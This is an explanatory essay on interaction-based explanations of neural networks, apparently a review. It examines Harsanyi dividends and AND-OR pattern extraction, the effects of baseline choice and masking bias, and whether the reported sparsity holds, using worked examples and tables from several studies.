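No one can list the true patterns of an ordinary trained network, so Ren and colleagues tested their method on functions and rules they could write down. They measured the overlap between the true patterns and the top-ranked ones, where 1 means the two lists are identical. They compared the Harsanyi dividend with the Shapley interaction index and the related Shapley-Taylor index, whose maximum pattern size they set to two or three variables.

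| What they explained | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, up to 2 | Shapley-Taylor, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions with sigmoid terms | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR rules | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The first row covers 100 random functions of ten variables, each with 10 to 100 terms. Every term is a product, which is the form of pattern the method detects, so the theorem guarantees the perfect overlap. In another version, the terms had different coefficients, as in 3x₁ − 2x₂x₃, and the method recovered them perfectly for the same reason.

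The second row is only slightly harder. One example contains sigmoid(5x₄x₅ − 5x₆ − 2.5), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This term is about 0.92 when x₄ and x₅ are 1 and x₆ is 0, and at most about 0.08 otherwise, so it is very nearly an AND of those three conditions. The Shapley interaction index did almost as well as the dividend here.

The index scores low on the sums of products mostly because of how it is defined. It gives a set of variables its own dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it. If three patterns of three variables each have an effect of 1 and all contain the same pair, the pair gets half of each effect, or 1.5 in total, and outranks all three patterns. This is sensible for measuring how strongly two variables interact overall, but bad for recovering a list of products. The Shapley-Taylor index also can't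 recover the true patterns when they are larger than its maximum size, because it gives every set above that size a value of zero.

The trained networks are a more meaningful test because no theorem guaranteed their results. Ren and colleagues wrote ten rules, such as "x₁ and x₂ are positive, or x₃ and x₅ are positive". For each rule, they labelled 100,000 random inputs of eight variables and trained networks on the labels. They counted a group of variables as a true pattern for an input if every variable in the group was above 0.5.

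Even here, the list of true patterns is questionable. Suppose a network's score were exactly 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't, and both halves of the rule hold for some input. Then {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₅} each have an effect of 1. The score with all four variables visible is still 1, so the set of all four has an effect of −1 to correct for the double counting. This effect is as strong as the other two, but Ren and colleagues don't include the set among the true patterns. A network that had learned the rule perfectly could therefore get a lower overlap. This case may have been rare in the test. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, two given variables are both above 0.5 in about one input in ten, and all four are above 0.5 in about one in a hundred.

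A test less favourable to the method would use functions not built from ANDs, such as the sum and square above, and check whether the patterns help a reader work out how each function was built.

### Why the errors are close to zero

Ren and colleagues' comparison of Shapley values and dividends on masked census inputs was part of a larger experiment with more methods and datasets. They call the mean squared error "unfaithfulness", and average it over all the masked states and over the training inputs. These are the results for five-layer networks trained on three tables of data:

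| Method | TV news | Census income | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 125.5 | 55.6 | 11,000 |
| Input × gradient | 738.7 | 408.1 | 140,000 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 317.6 | 155.1 | 140,000 |
| Occlusion | 1,386.2 | 638.7 | 62,000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6,231.2 | 2,726.1 | 120,000 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to 2 | 182.0 | 34.7 | 7,685 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to 3 | 177.7 | 41.0 | 10,000 |
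| Harsanyi dividend | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first four methods give one number to each variable, and the others give numbers to sets. Ren and colleagues kept all 2^n effects, so the exact matching theorem applies and the errors in the bottom row are only rounding. On the census data, a squared error of 8.5 × 10⁻¹² means the sum is typically wrong by about three millionths. The larger error for bike rentals probably reflects larger scores, since that network predicts a number of bikes.

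The comparison is unfair to the Shapley interaction index as well as to Shapley values. If a pattern of three variables has an effect of 1, the index gives 1 to the triple, 1/2 to each of the three pairs and 1/3 to each single variable. These add up to 3.5, although the score is only 1.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) characterizes a measure of faithfulness by the comparisons it uses, how it assesses each one, and how it combines the results. In this experiment, the comparisons are the same masked states the researchers used to calculate the dividends. The theorem would not have guaranteed a winner if they had compared the methods on sentences with replaced words, or allowed each method the same small number of effects.

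We can learn more about the networks from the rival methods' errors, because no theorem fixes them in advance. In Ren and colleagues' tests on images, the Shapley-Taylor index with sets of up to three variables had a mean squared error of 0.47 on handwritten digits and 0.045 on photographs of faces. A digit with eight parts has 255 possible patterns, and only 92 of them have three parts or fewer. If larger patterns had strong effects, an index limited to these 92 would usually have large errors. The score for the handwritten 4 was about 9, so a typical error of about 0.7 (the square root of 0.47) suggests that these networks' scores for digits came mostly from patterns with only a few parts.

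## Is there only one way to split the score?

For one input and one choice of baseline values, only one list of AND effects matches every masked score. But if a researcher allows other kinds of pattern, other lists also match the same scores exactly, and some are far shorter.

Suppose a score is 1 when at least one of three variables is present and 0 when all are hidden. Each variable raises the score from 0 to 1 by itself, so each has an AND effect of +1. Two variables together also score 1, but their separate effects add up to 2, so each pair has an effect of −1. When all three are present, the effects of the single variables and pairs add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so the triple needs an effect of +1. These seven AND patterns give the same scores as a single OR pattern with an effect of 1, which counts when at least one of its variables is present. With ten variables, the same rule requires 1,023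 AND patterns or one OR pattern.

Suppose the score follows a rule called parity, so it is +1 when an odd number of the three variables is present and −1 when the number is even. With all three hidden, zero variables are present, and zero is even, so the constant is −1. Showing one variable raises the score to +1, so each variable has an AND effect of +2. Showing two brings the score back to −1, so each pair has an effect of −1 − (−1 + 2 + 2) = −4. The triple has an effect of 1 − (−1 + 6 − 12) = +8. The effects double in size with each added variable, so with ten variables the largest pattern has an effect of −1,024, although the score is always 1 or −1. Using OR patterns alone doesn't avoid this growth, since their effects are also +2, −4 and +8.

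A score can also be split into parity terms, each of which adds its effect when an odd number of its variables are present and subtracts it when the number is even. Any score can be written exactly as a constant plus a sum of parity terms, called its Fourier expansion. The parity rule needs only one parity term, with an effect of 1.

The table gives the smallest number of terms that reproduces each rule exactly for three variables, leaving out the constant.

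| Rule | AND only | OR only | AND and OR together | Parity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are present | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| At least one is present | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| At least two are present | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| An odd number is present | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

No column is best in every row, so a researcher who claims that a network relies on few patterns has to specify the kind of pattern. "At least two" is simple to say in English, but it takes four terms in all of these vocabularies.

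AND and OR are reasonable choices for language because an idiom needs all its words and either of two insults is enough to make a review negative, whereas the meaning of a sentence rarely depends on whether it has an odd number of words. But this argument is about which explanations people can read, and it doesn't establish how a network works.

### How the AND-OR method chooses a list

Li and Zhang introduce OR patterns in their technical note, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, with the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make it negative. They prove that if a researcher allows only OR patterns, their effects are unique too:

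w_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}), summed over all sets T contained in S

N∖T means every variable except those in T. The AND formula uses scores with every variable outside S hidden, while the OR formula uses scores with all of them visible. The OR formula applies to every set except the empty one, whose effect is the score with every variable hidden.

In a made-up example, "boring" and "disappointing" are the only input variables and the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The network's score for "negative" is 0 with both words hidden, 2 with only "boring" visible, 2.5 with only "disappointing" visible, and 3 with both visible. The OR effects are 0.5 for "boring", 1 for "disappointing" and −(3 − 2.5 − 2 + 0) = 1.5 for the pair, which add up to 3. The AND effects are 2 for "boring", 2.5 for "disappointing" and −1.5 for the pair, which also add up to 3.

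Without the minus sign in front of the OR formula, all three OR effects would have the wrong sign and add up to −3. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* shows that the minus sign is there because an OR pattern is an AND pattern with "hidden" and "visible" swapped. Hiding both words together lowers the score by 1.5, so the sign has to be reversed to give the effect of showing them.

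When both kinds of pattern are allowed, ten variables have 2,048 possible effects but only 1,024 scores to match, so infinitely many lists match exactly. Li and Zhang's method searches among them for the one with the smallest total effect. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, describe the procedure step by step, using the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine". Leaving out their additions for comparing several networks, it works like this:

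1. Run the network on every masked state and record each score v.
2. Divide each score into v_and = 0.5v + γ and v_or = 0.5v − γ. Each masked state has its own γ, and the two parts add up to v whatever its value.
3. Calculate the AND effects from v_and and the OR effects from v_or.
4. Add up the absolute values of all the effects. Adjust the γs to reduce this total, and repeat from step 2 with the new γs until it stops falling.
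5. Keep the effects above a threshold as the salient patterns.

The half in step 2 is only a starting point. If γ is 0.5v in every state, the whole score goes to the AND patterns, and if it is −0.5v, the whole score goes to the OR patterns. For the two words above, this gives:

| Division of the score | AND effects | OR effects | Total of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AND | 2, 2.5, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
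| Half to each | 1, 1.25, −0.75 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 4.5 |
| All to OR | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3 |

The method selects the last row. No list can have a total below 3, because the effects must add up to the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. A list reaches this minimum when none of its effects cancel each other out. So the method minimises cancellation rather than the number of patterns. The first and last rows both have three patterns, but the first has twice the total.

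Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to make many of the numbers exactly zero, which is why statisticians use the same approach, known as the lasso, to find short formulas. Chen and colleagues give an example where this helps, a function of five variables made by adding three AND rules and one OR rule. Those four patterns describe the function exactly, with absolute values that add up to 4, but so do six AND patterns, with absolute values that add up to 6.

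*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* has an error in its appendix that matters to anyone implementing the method. The formula for the OR effects in terms of γ uses the score for T where it needs the score for N∖T. With that formula, the lowest possible total would always equal the total of the plain AND effects, so adding OR patterns could not lower it. The paper gives the correct formula just before this one.

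### Removing small irregularities

A small error in the scores can become a large error in an effect. We calculate the effect of a pattern of order |S| by adding and subtracting 2^|S| scores. If each score has independent noise with variance σ², the variances add even where the scores are subtracted, so the noise in the effect has variance 2^|S|σ². Chen and colleagues prove this for both AND and OR patterns.

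If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise in a pattern's effect has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for a single variable, 0.28 for a pattern of five and 1.6 for a pattern of ten. The last is larger than the effect of 1.3 for {take, it, easy} in the earlier example, so noise too small to matter in any one score could look like an important ten-word pattern.

"Noise" here means small irregularities that the researcher doesn't want to explain. The word is slightly misleading, since a network normally gives the same score whenever it receives the same masked input. Chen and colleagues describe these irregularities as signals that "cannot be modeled as AND-OR interactions". The exact matching theorem guarantees that they can be, although it would take a great many patterns.

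To remove irregularities from the scores, the method may change each score slightly before dividing it. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5 per cent of the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden, and Chen and colleagues use 2 per cent. The search chooses these changes together with the γs to reduce the total as much as possible. It doesn't estimate which irregularities are noise, so it may also remove small regularities that the network did learn. If every score may move by up to ε, the effect of a ten-variable pattern may move by up to 1,024ε, so the changes can reduce the total a lot while leaving no score wrong by more than ε.

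The version that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026 is the same idea in a simpler form. It has no γ and chooses the effects directly:

minimise the sum of |w_and(S)| + |w_or(S)| over all sets S, with an error of at most ε on every masked state

Any choice of effects divides each score into an AND part and an OR part, so this search covers the same lists. It differs in the permitted error, ε, which is set for all inputs at 2 per cent of the average gap between the fully hidden and fully visible scores. The match is therefore much looser than 2 per cent for an input with a small gap. If the average gap is 10, ε is 0.2, which is 20 per cent of the gap for an input whose score changes by only 1.

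### Different lists with the same total

Even the smallest total doesn't always identify one list. For "boring" and "disappointing", the OR effects of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have a total of 3. But so does this list:

- "disappointing" alone: 0.5
- "boring" AND "disappointing": 0.5
- "boring" OR "disappointing": 2

Both lists give exactly the required scores: 2 for "boring", 2.5 for "disappointing" and 3 for both words together. They are also equally long and equally good by the method's own standard. But "boring" has an effect of its own only in the first list, while in the second the two words reinforce each other when they appear together.

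The tie arises because, for two words, adding 1 for each word present gives the same total as adding 1 if at least one is present and another 1 if both are. The method can therefore replace two single-word patterns with an AND pattern and an OR pattern of both words without changing the score or the number of patterns. It could then describe two words that contribute independently as having two joint effects.

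Chen and colleagues found that the choice of list is a serious problem in practice. They ran the method twice on the same sentence and network, starting from different random values of γ, and compared the 100 strongest AND patterns and the 100 strongest OR patterns from each run. The networks were two sizes of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences.

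| Network | Overlap of AND patterns | Overlap of OR patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

These overlaps are very low. Chen and colleagues usually select eight to ten variables per input. Ten variables give 1,024 possible sets, so two random selections of 100 sets would overlap by about 10 per cent. The top 100 probably includes many weak patterns, whose ranking is bound to be unstable, but in an example from BERT-large the two runs differed even among the five strongest.

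They attribute the differences to "local minima", meaning that the search gets stuck in different dips. That can't be quite right for this method, because the total is a convex function of the γs, so every local minimum is equally low. The differences must come from ties like the one above, or from searches that stopped before reaching the bottom. More computing would fix only the early stopping. Starting every γ at zero, as Li and Zhang usually do, makes the result repeatable, but the resulting list is no truer than others with the same total.

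Chen and colleagues conclude that "Only achieving sparsity is not enough", so they analyse several networks together. For each set of variables, the new total to be minimised counts mainly the largest effect among the networks. Once one network has a strong pattern, including it in the others adds little to the total. In one example with the two BERT models, 25 of the 50 strongest patterns in each were shared, compared with 16 with the older method. This is a reasonable way to choose between equally good lists, but because the search now favours shared patterns, the higher overlap is weak evidence that the networks learned the same things.

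### Is a short list a finding or a product of the search?

A similar objection applies to the shortness of the lists. The method looks for lists with small totals, which tend to be short, so we would expect it to find short ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that their objective "is designed to encourage sparsity" and treat it as an open question whether the resulting effects are sparse.

Although the score can be split in more than one way, any list must still match the score of every masked state. If the 1,024 scores were random numbers, an exact match would almost certainly need at least 1,024 non-zero terms, even with 2,048 to choose from. Allowing a 2 per cent error would shorten the list a little, but short lists could still match only a small fraction of the possible tables of random scores. So if a short list closely matches all of a network's scores, those scores must have a regular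 structure. Searching for a short list can't create that structure, though it can pick the description that makes it look simplest.

I think the reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection, that the method could make any network look simple.

Even so, part of the measured shortness comes from the search and the larger vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared their lists with the same networks' plain AND effects, which involve no search, and found the plain effects less sparse. A fair test of what training contributes would be to run the same search on an untrained network, with the same variables and error limit, and compare the lengths of the two lists.

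The choice of pattern types also limits what a short list of patterns can show. Zhang and colleagues call sparsity "an intrinsic organizing principle of the network's learned logic", partly because they found similar sparsity in small and large models. But they also describe their method as a projection onto AND and OR patterns, and concede that these "are not the only possible representation" of what a network does and that networks may use other kinds of patterns.

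The concession is correct, and it weakens the claim about an organizing principle. A network that calculates the parity of ten inputs follows a rule that fits in one sentence, but it needs 1,023 AND patterns. The group's proof that patterns should be few doesn't cover parity. A network with simple logic can therefore have a long AND-OR list. A short list for an input means that the network's scores on that input's masked states are easy to describe with AND and OR.

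## How do the masking and the choice of input variables affect the result?

Different baselines can give very different patterns, even for the same network and input.

Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and both are 1 in the input, so its score is 1. This table splits that score using four different baselines:

| Baseline for both numbers | Constant | {x₁} | {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
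| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 1. If the baseline is 0, hiding either number makes the product 0, so the pair accounts for the whole score. If it is 0.5, the score is 0.25 with both numbers hidden, 0.5 with one hidden and 1 with neither hidden. The pair's effect is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and each number also has an effect of 0.25 by itself. If the baseline is 1, hiding a number doesn't change it, so there are no patterns.

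The difference grows with the number of variables. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (also listed with "Masked" in place of "Absence"), Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) multiply five numbers, each equal to 1. A baseline of 0 gives one pattern containing all five numbers. A baseline of 0.5 gives a constant and 31 patterns, each with an effect of 1/32, so the pattern of all five has about 3 per cent of the patterns' total strength. They prove that in products like this, each incorrect baseline can double the number of patterns, and that the extra patterns contain fewer variables than the original. A mask that only partly hides the variables can therefore make a network seem to rely on small combinations of variables when it relies on a large one.

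Incorrect baselines can also reverse the sign of an attribution score. In another of their examples, the score is (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, the pair has an effect of 1 and each variable has a Shapley value of 0.5. With baselines of 1 and 1, the Shapley values are −1 and 0, so x₁ seems to lower the score.

"Incorrect" here means any baseline that doesn't make the product zero. But x₁x₂ also equals 0.25 + 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ + u₁u₂, where u₁ = x₁ − 0.5 and u₂ = x₂ − 0.5. In that formula, 0.5 is the natural baseline. x₁x₂ is shorter, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a researcher who sees only the scores can't tell which formula the network uses.

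### What takes the place of a hidden variable

Hiding a table column means replacing its value with the column's average, and hiding a word means replacing its embedding with a fixed one. For images, Zhang and colleagues first run the picture through the network's early layers, which produce a grid of numbers called a feature map. They divide this map into 5 × 5 blocks and hide a block by replacing every position in it with the same baseline vector. Each position in the map depends on a small region of the picture, so positions next to a hidden block may still hold some information about it.

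Their 3D objects are clouds of points, and they hide a part by moving its points to the centre of the whole cloud. A motorbike with hidden wheels has all its wheel points at the centre, and one with every part hidden is a single dot.

These masks can add information as well as remove it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues point out that grey or black squares may create new edges in a picture, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes. To compare masks, they hid random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. They added up the absolute effects in each masked picture, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided by the total for the original picture. A lower ratio means masking removed more patterns or created fewer new ones.

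| Mask | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Likely values given the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baselines | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The ratio of 1.17 means the digits had stronger effects after masking than before. Average values did well on digits but were the worst choice for photographs, so a mask that works on one dataset may fail on another. The learned baselines did best on both, partly because they are trained to reduce the strength of the effects, which is what the ratio measures.

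### Learning baselines that make the list shorter

Ren and colleagues adjust the baselines to minimize the sum of the absolute effects. Each baseline starts at the variable's average and can move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On 20 samples from the TV news data, the learned baselines usually gave fewer strong effects than the averages did. Ren and colleagues call learning the baselines the "safest" way to shorten the list, because exact matching holds for any baseline.

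Learning the baselines changes the masked inputs, so the effects match a different table of scores, one that is easier to describe. The search for the shortest AND-OR list, in the previous section, instead looks for a simpler description of nearly the same scores.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues argue that hiding a variable should remove every pattern that contains it without adding new ones. If the baseline value that replaces the variable leaves part of its effect behind, the remainder shows up as extra patterns. They therefore define the true absence of a variable as the state that triggers the fewest patterns, citing Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

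Checking every pattern for every possible baseline would take too long. The method instead relies on a theorem that incorrect baselines break large patterns into small ones, and looks for baselines that make the small patterns weak. In practice, it reduces how much each variable changes the score when few other variables are visible.

In a test on 100 random formulas where the correct baseline of each variable was either 0 or 1, the learned value was closer to the correct one for at least 98 per cent of variables, whichever of three starting values was used. On a set of formulas from an earlier study, the figure was between 87 and 92 per cent. Effects had an average strength of 5.53 in a normal image and only 0.23 in white noise, which supports the idea that an input without information triggers few patterns.

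It is easier to choose a value for "absent" in the formulas than in real data, though, because each variable in a formula has a value that switches off the terms it appears in. A person's age has no such value, and Ren, Zhou and colleagues accept that people usually can't determine the correct baselines for real images.

Choosing the baselines that give the shortest list also isn't enough to define absence. For a single input, using the input's own values as the baselines gives the shortest list, as in the third row of the first table, because masking then changes nothing and every effect is zero. Keeping the baselines close to the average, as Ren and colleagues do, prevents this in most cases. Using the same baselines for many different inputs also helps, since the baselines can't equal all of those inputs.

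### Masked inputs that the network never saw in training

Experiments support the objection that networks may behave unusually on masked inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies missingness bias, a systematic distortion in a model's predictions caused by replacing parts of the input.

One example is a network that looks for tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified a complete scan as "tumor", but classified the same scan as "healthy" when researchers blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the central regions, where tumours were most likely to be.

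They found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden. This matters for interaction patterns because the calculation uses every masked state, and with ten variables, 638 of the 1,024 states have at least half of the variables hidden. The AND effect of a pair uses only states with at least eight of the ten variables hidden. The smallest AND patterns, which are the easiest to read, therefore depend on the most heavily masked inputs. Small OR patterns depend on lightly masked inputs, because the OR formula hides only variables inside the pattern.

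To see what the bias could do to a list of patterns, suppose a scan has three regions. The tumour is in region A and adds 3 to the score for "tumor" whenever A is visible. Regions B and C are irrelevant, but the score falls by 2 whenever at least two regions are hidden. The AND effects are then:

| Pattern | Effect |
|---|---|
| none (constant) | −2 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 2 |
| A, C | 2 |
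| B, C | 2 |
| A, B, C | −4 |

The listed effects match all eight scores exactly, but all four joint patterns, including the strongest effect, come from the network's response to masking. A reader might conclude that the network compares the tumour with the surrounding tissue, when it only detects the tumour.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that a baseline that looks strange to a person is not necessarily strange to the network. They judge a baseline by whether it removes patterns without creating new ones. That test would detect the problem in the example above, since a better baseline would remove the four joint patterns. But it can miss a simpler bias. If each hidden region lowered the score by 0.5, B and C would each get an effect of 0.5 and there would be no joint patterns. The list of patterns would then be short but would still misrepresent what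 the network responds to in a complete scan.

Sridhar and colleagues also tried several remedies. Replacing hidden values with more natural ones gave inconsistent results. Models built to accept missing values were not always better. In XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, this feature made the bias worse on two medical datasets. Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and adds a linear adjustment to its output scores, fitted so that predictions for masked inputs agree with those for the complete inputs. This consistently reduced the bias across medical images, questions and tables, and often worked as well as retraining the network.

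The tests of the adjustment used LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each variable one number, not interaction patterns. Applying it to patterns may be harder, because it worked better when each amount of masking had its own adjustment, and one pattern's effect combines scores from states with different amounts of masking. Switching between adjustments could create or remove joint effects. The resulting patterns would also describe the adjusted network, which may not be the one a researcher wants to explain.

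### Variables that stay visible all the time

To keep the number of masked states manageable, Zhang and colleagues mask only combinations of the ten blocks of an image's feature map that have the highest average activation. The other 15 blocks always stay visible.

This changes what the effects mean. In the "take it easy" example, keeping "it" visible raised the effect of {take, easy} from 0.1 to 1.4, because it then included the 1.3 from the full phrase. With two always-visible variables, i and j, the reported effect of a set S has four terms:

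reported effect of S = w(S) + w(S and i) + w(S and j) + w(S and i and j)

In general, the reported effect for S is the sum of w(S ∪ K) over every set K of always-visible variables, including the empty set. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove this in an appendix as a general fact about what a group of variables adds in a given context.

When 15 of the 25 blocks are always visible, each reported effect is the sum of 2^15 = 32,768 effects from the full split over all 25 blocks. An effect reported for a pair of blocks might come from that pair alone, from a pattern of 17 blocks, or from thousands of patterns of different sizes. A reported zero might be the sum of two strong effects that cancel out. The effects of patterns made only of always-visible blocks are added to the constant, however strong they are, so they aren't reported separately.

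When Zhang and colleagues report that an image has few salient patterns, they count only combinations of the ten selected blocks, with everything else held fixed. Their result doesn't show that a split over all 25 blocks would also have few salient patterns, or that its patterns would be small.

Leaving the other blocks visible reduces computation. It also keeps the masked picture closer to the pictures the network was trained on, because at most ten of the 25 blocks are hidden, and this should reduce missingness bias. The effects can sensibly be read as how these ten blocks work together in this particular picture, but the blocks may not have the same effects in other pictures.

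### Grouping tokens into phrases and pixels into parts

A researcher can cover the whole input with fewer variables by grouping its pieces. When Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions of their proof that patterns should be few, they merged neighbouring blocks into 12 pairs, with one block left over. This gave 13 variables and 8,192 masked states, and every block was masked in some of those states. They counted salient patterns with a different set of ten variables, so the two sets of results describe different splits.

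Grouping also adds effects together. If "take it" becomes one variable in the earlier example, its effect is the sum of the effects of {take}, {it} and {take, it}, which is 0.1. The joint effect of "take it" and "easy" is the sum of the effects of {take, easy}, {it, easy} and {take, it, easy}, which is 1.4. With the 0.5 for "easy", the total is still 2.0, but there are at most three patterns instead of seven, and the largest has two variables instead of three. If the whole phrase is one variable, there is a single pattern of order one. The order of a network's patterns therefore depends on the choice of variables.

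Dividing inputs into parts that people can name makes them easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues divide faces into nine parts, such as the nose, mouth and hair, so that they can look for the same pattern in another photograph. A fixed square patch might contain an eye in one photograph and a cheek in the next. However, people choose the boundaries, and the network may combine the pixels differently.

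Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, observe that no theory determines whether the input variables should be pixels or regions for images, or tokens or words for text. A group of variables can have an attribution score that differs from the sum of its members' scores, and they trace the difference to interaction patterns that contain only some of the group's members.

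That explanation is correct for the group score they define, but with ordinary Shapley values, a group's value can differ from the sum of its members' values for another reason. If {take, it, easy} is the only pattern and has an effect of 3, each word gets 1, so "take" and "it" get 2 together. If "take it" becomes one variable, the pattern has two members and each gets 1.5. The phrase gets less because it now counts as one variable instead of two, even though no pattern contains only part of it.

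Their most useful proposal is a test of whether a group of input variables can sensibly be treated as one unit. They add up the strength of all the effects that involve any of the group's members and calculate the share that comes from patterns containing the whole group. For networks trained on formulas with known patterns, this share averaged 0.95 for groups whose members always appeared together in the patterns and 0.01 for groups whose members never appeared together.

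The test was also tried on sentences from film reviews, with ten hand-picked words as the variables. In BERT-large, "mesmerizing performances" had a share of 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", had 0.43. The coherent phrase had the higher share, as expected, but these are two chosen examples, and 0.43 is far from the near-zero result for bad groups in the formulas. The test also requires the input to be split into smaller variables first, so it can suggest which of the ten words to merge, but not whether those ten words were the right choice.

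## How few patterns are enough, and does this hold for long inputs?

The Shanghai group has counted the salient patterns in several kinds of trained network, usually finding between 10 and 100 per input. All of these counts come from inputs with few enough variables for the researchers to run the network on every masked state. The threshold separating salient from negligible patterns also differs between papers.

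| Study | Which patterns the researchers keep | Patterns per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Those left after removing the least useful, one at a time | 10 to 100 |
| Li and Zhang | Those above 5% of the input's largest effect | 20 to 80 |
| Chen and colleagues | The 100 strongest of each type | Fixed in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Those above 2% of the average gap between the full and the fully hidden score | 10.2 to 79.1 on average |

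Ren and colleagues started with the full list of AND effects and repeatedly removed the pattern whose removal least worsened the fit to the masked scores. To judge whether the remaining patterns were enough, they divided the total strength of those patterns by the sum of that total and the unexplained part of the full input's score.

This ratio can be misleadingly high, because it is calculated only on the full input. Suppose {a} has an effect of 4, {b} an effect of 3 and {b, c} an effect of −3. The full score is 4, so keeping only {a} gives a ratio of 100 per cent. Hiding c raises the score to 7, but the shortened list still gives 4.

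They also found that on the TV news data, adversarially trained networks needed fewer patterns to reach the same ratio than normally trained networks of the same design.

Li and Zhang set the threshold separately for each input, at 5 per cent of its largest effect, or 10 per cent in some later tests. One very strong pattern therefore raises the threshold for all the others. Their inputs were also small. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, which gives 512 possible AND patterns, and the wifi dataset has seven signal strengths, which gives only 128 such patterns. Twenty patterns out of 128 is 16 per cent, which is not very sparse.

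The largest set of measurements comes from Zhang and colleagues (August 2026). They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, one from each category of the ImageNet dataset, and the 3D shape classifier PointNet on 100 motorbikes. They also tested language models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences about subjects such as monetary policy and public health.

The table gives the lowest and highest averages among these models, out of 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, or 1,024 for PointNet. The number of effects stayed fairly stable as the models grew, so short lists aren't limited to small networks, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

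The researchers chose the ten words or phrases in each sentence by hand, looking for ones with a clear meaning. The counts for text therefore describe selected parts of an input, as do the counts for images, which cover only the ten most active blocks.

The threshold for counting a pattern as salient is the same for every input to a model, so an input that barely moves the network's score may have few salient patterns only because all its patterns have small effects.

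A threshold on each effect also doesn't limit the sum of the discarded effects. If 79 of 2,048 effects are salient, the other 1,969 could each be just under 2 per cent of the average gap. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 39 times that gap. So the researchers can't tell from the count alone that the rest are negligible, and they need to check how well the short list reproduces the scores.

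### What an R² of 0.997 means

Zhang and colleagues checked this by keeping the 100 strongest effects for each input and using them to predict the score of every masked state. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and an R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the input's average score. Across models, R² was 0.997 ± 0.002.

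This is a very close fit, with a typical error of about 5 per cent of the scores' standard deviation. A list of 100 patterns could not fit nearly this well by luck. If the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers from a bell curve, the 100 largest parity terms would account for only about 43 per cent of the variation. AND and OR patterns would give a somewhat different figure, but no choice of 100 from the 2,048 could realistically reach 99.7 per cent.

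The compression is smaller than the figure of 2,048 suggests, because there are only 1,024 scores to reproduce. A hundred effects replace about ten times as many scores, or about five times as many for PointNet, which has 512 scores. To make up for the missing patterns, the researchers also add a constant to each input's predictions, equal to the average remaining error.

The fit uses more patterns than are counted as salient. For a model with 10.2 salient patterns per input, the R² is based on 100 patterns, so about 90 of them are below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the salient patterns fit by themselves, which someone would need to know before reading only those ten.

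R² can also be high when the prediction is far off for the full input, which is the one the researcher wants to explain, because the full input is only one of 1,024 masked states. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the only prediction error is 3 on the full input, R² is still 0.998.

Patterns with many variables cause most of this problem. With ten input variables, dropping a single-variable pattern changes the prediction for half of all masked states, while dropping the ten-variable pattern changes it only for the full input. If the two patterns have equal effects, dropping the single-variable one adds 512 times as much squared error, so a method that minimises squared error will readily drop large patterns. In the "take it easy" example, dropping {take, it, easy} leaves seven of the eight predictions correct but makes the prediction for the complete phrase wrong by 1.3.

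### Three comparisons that are missing

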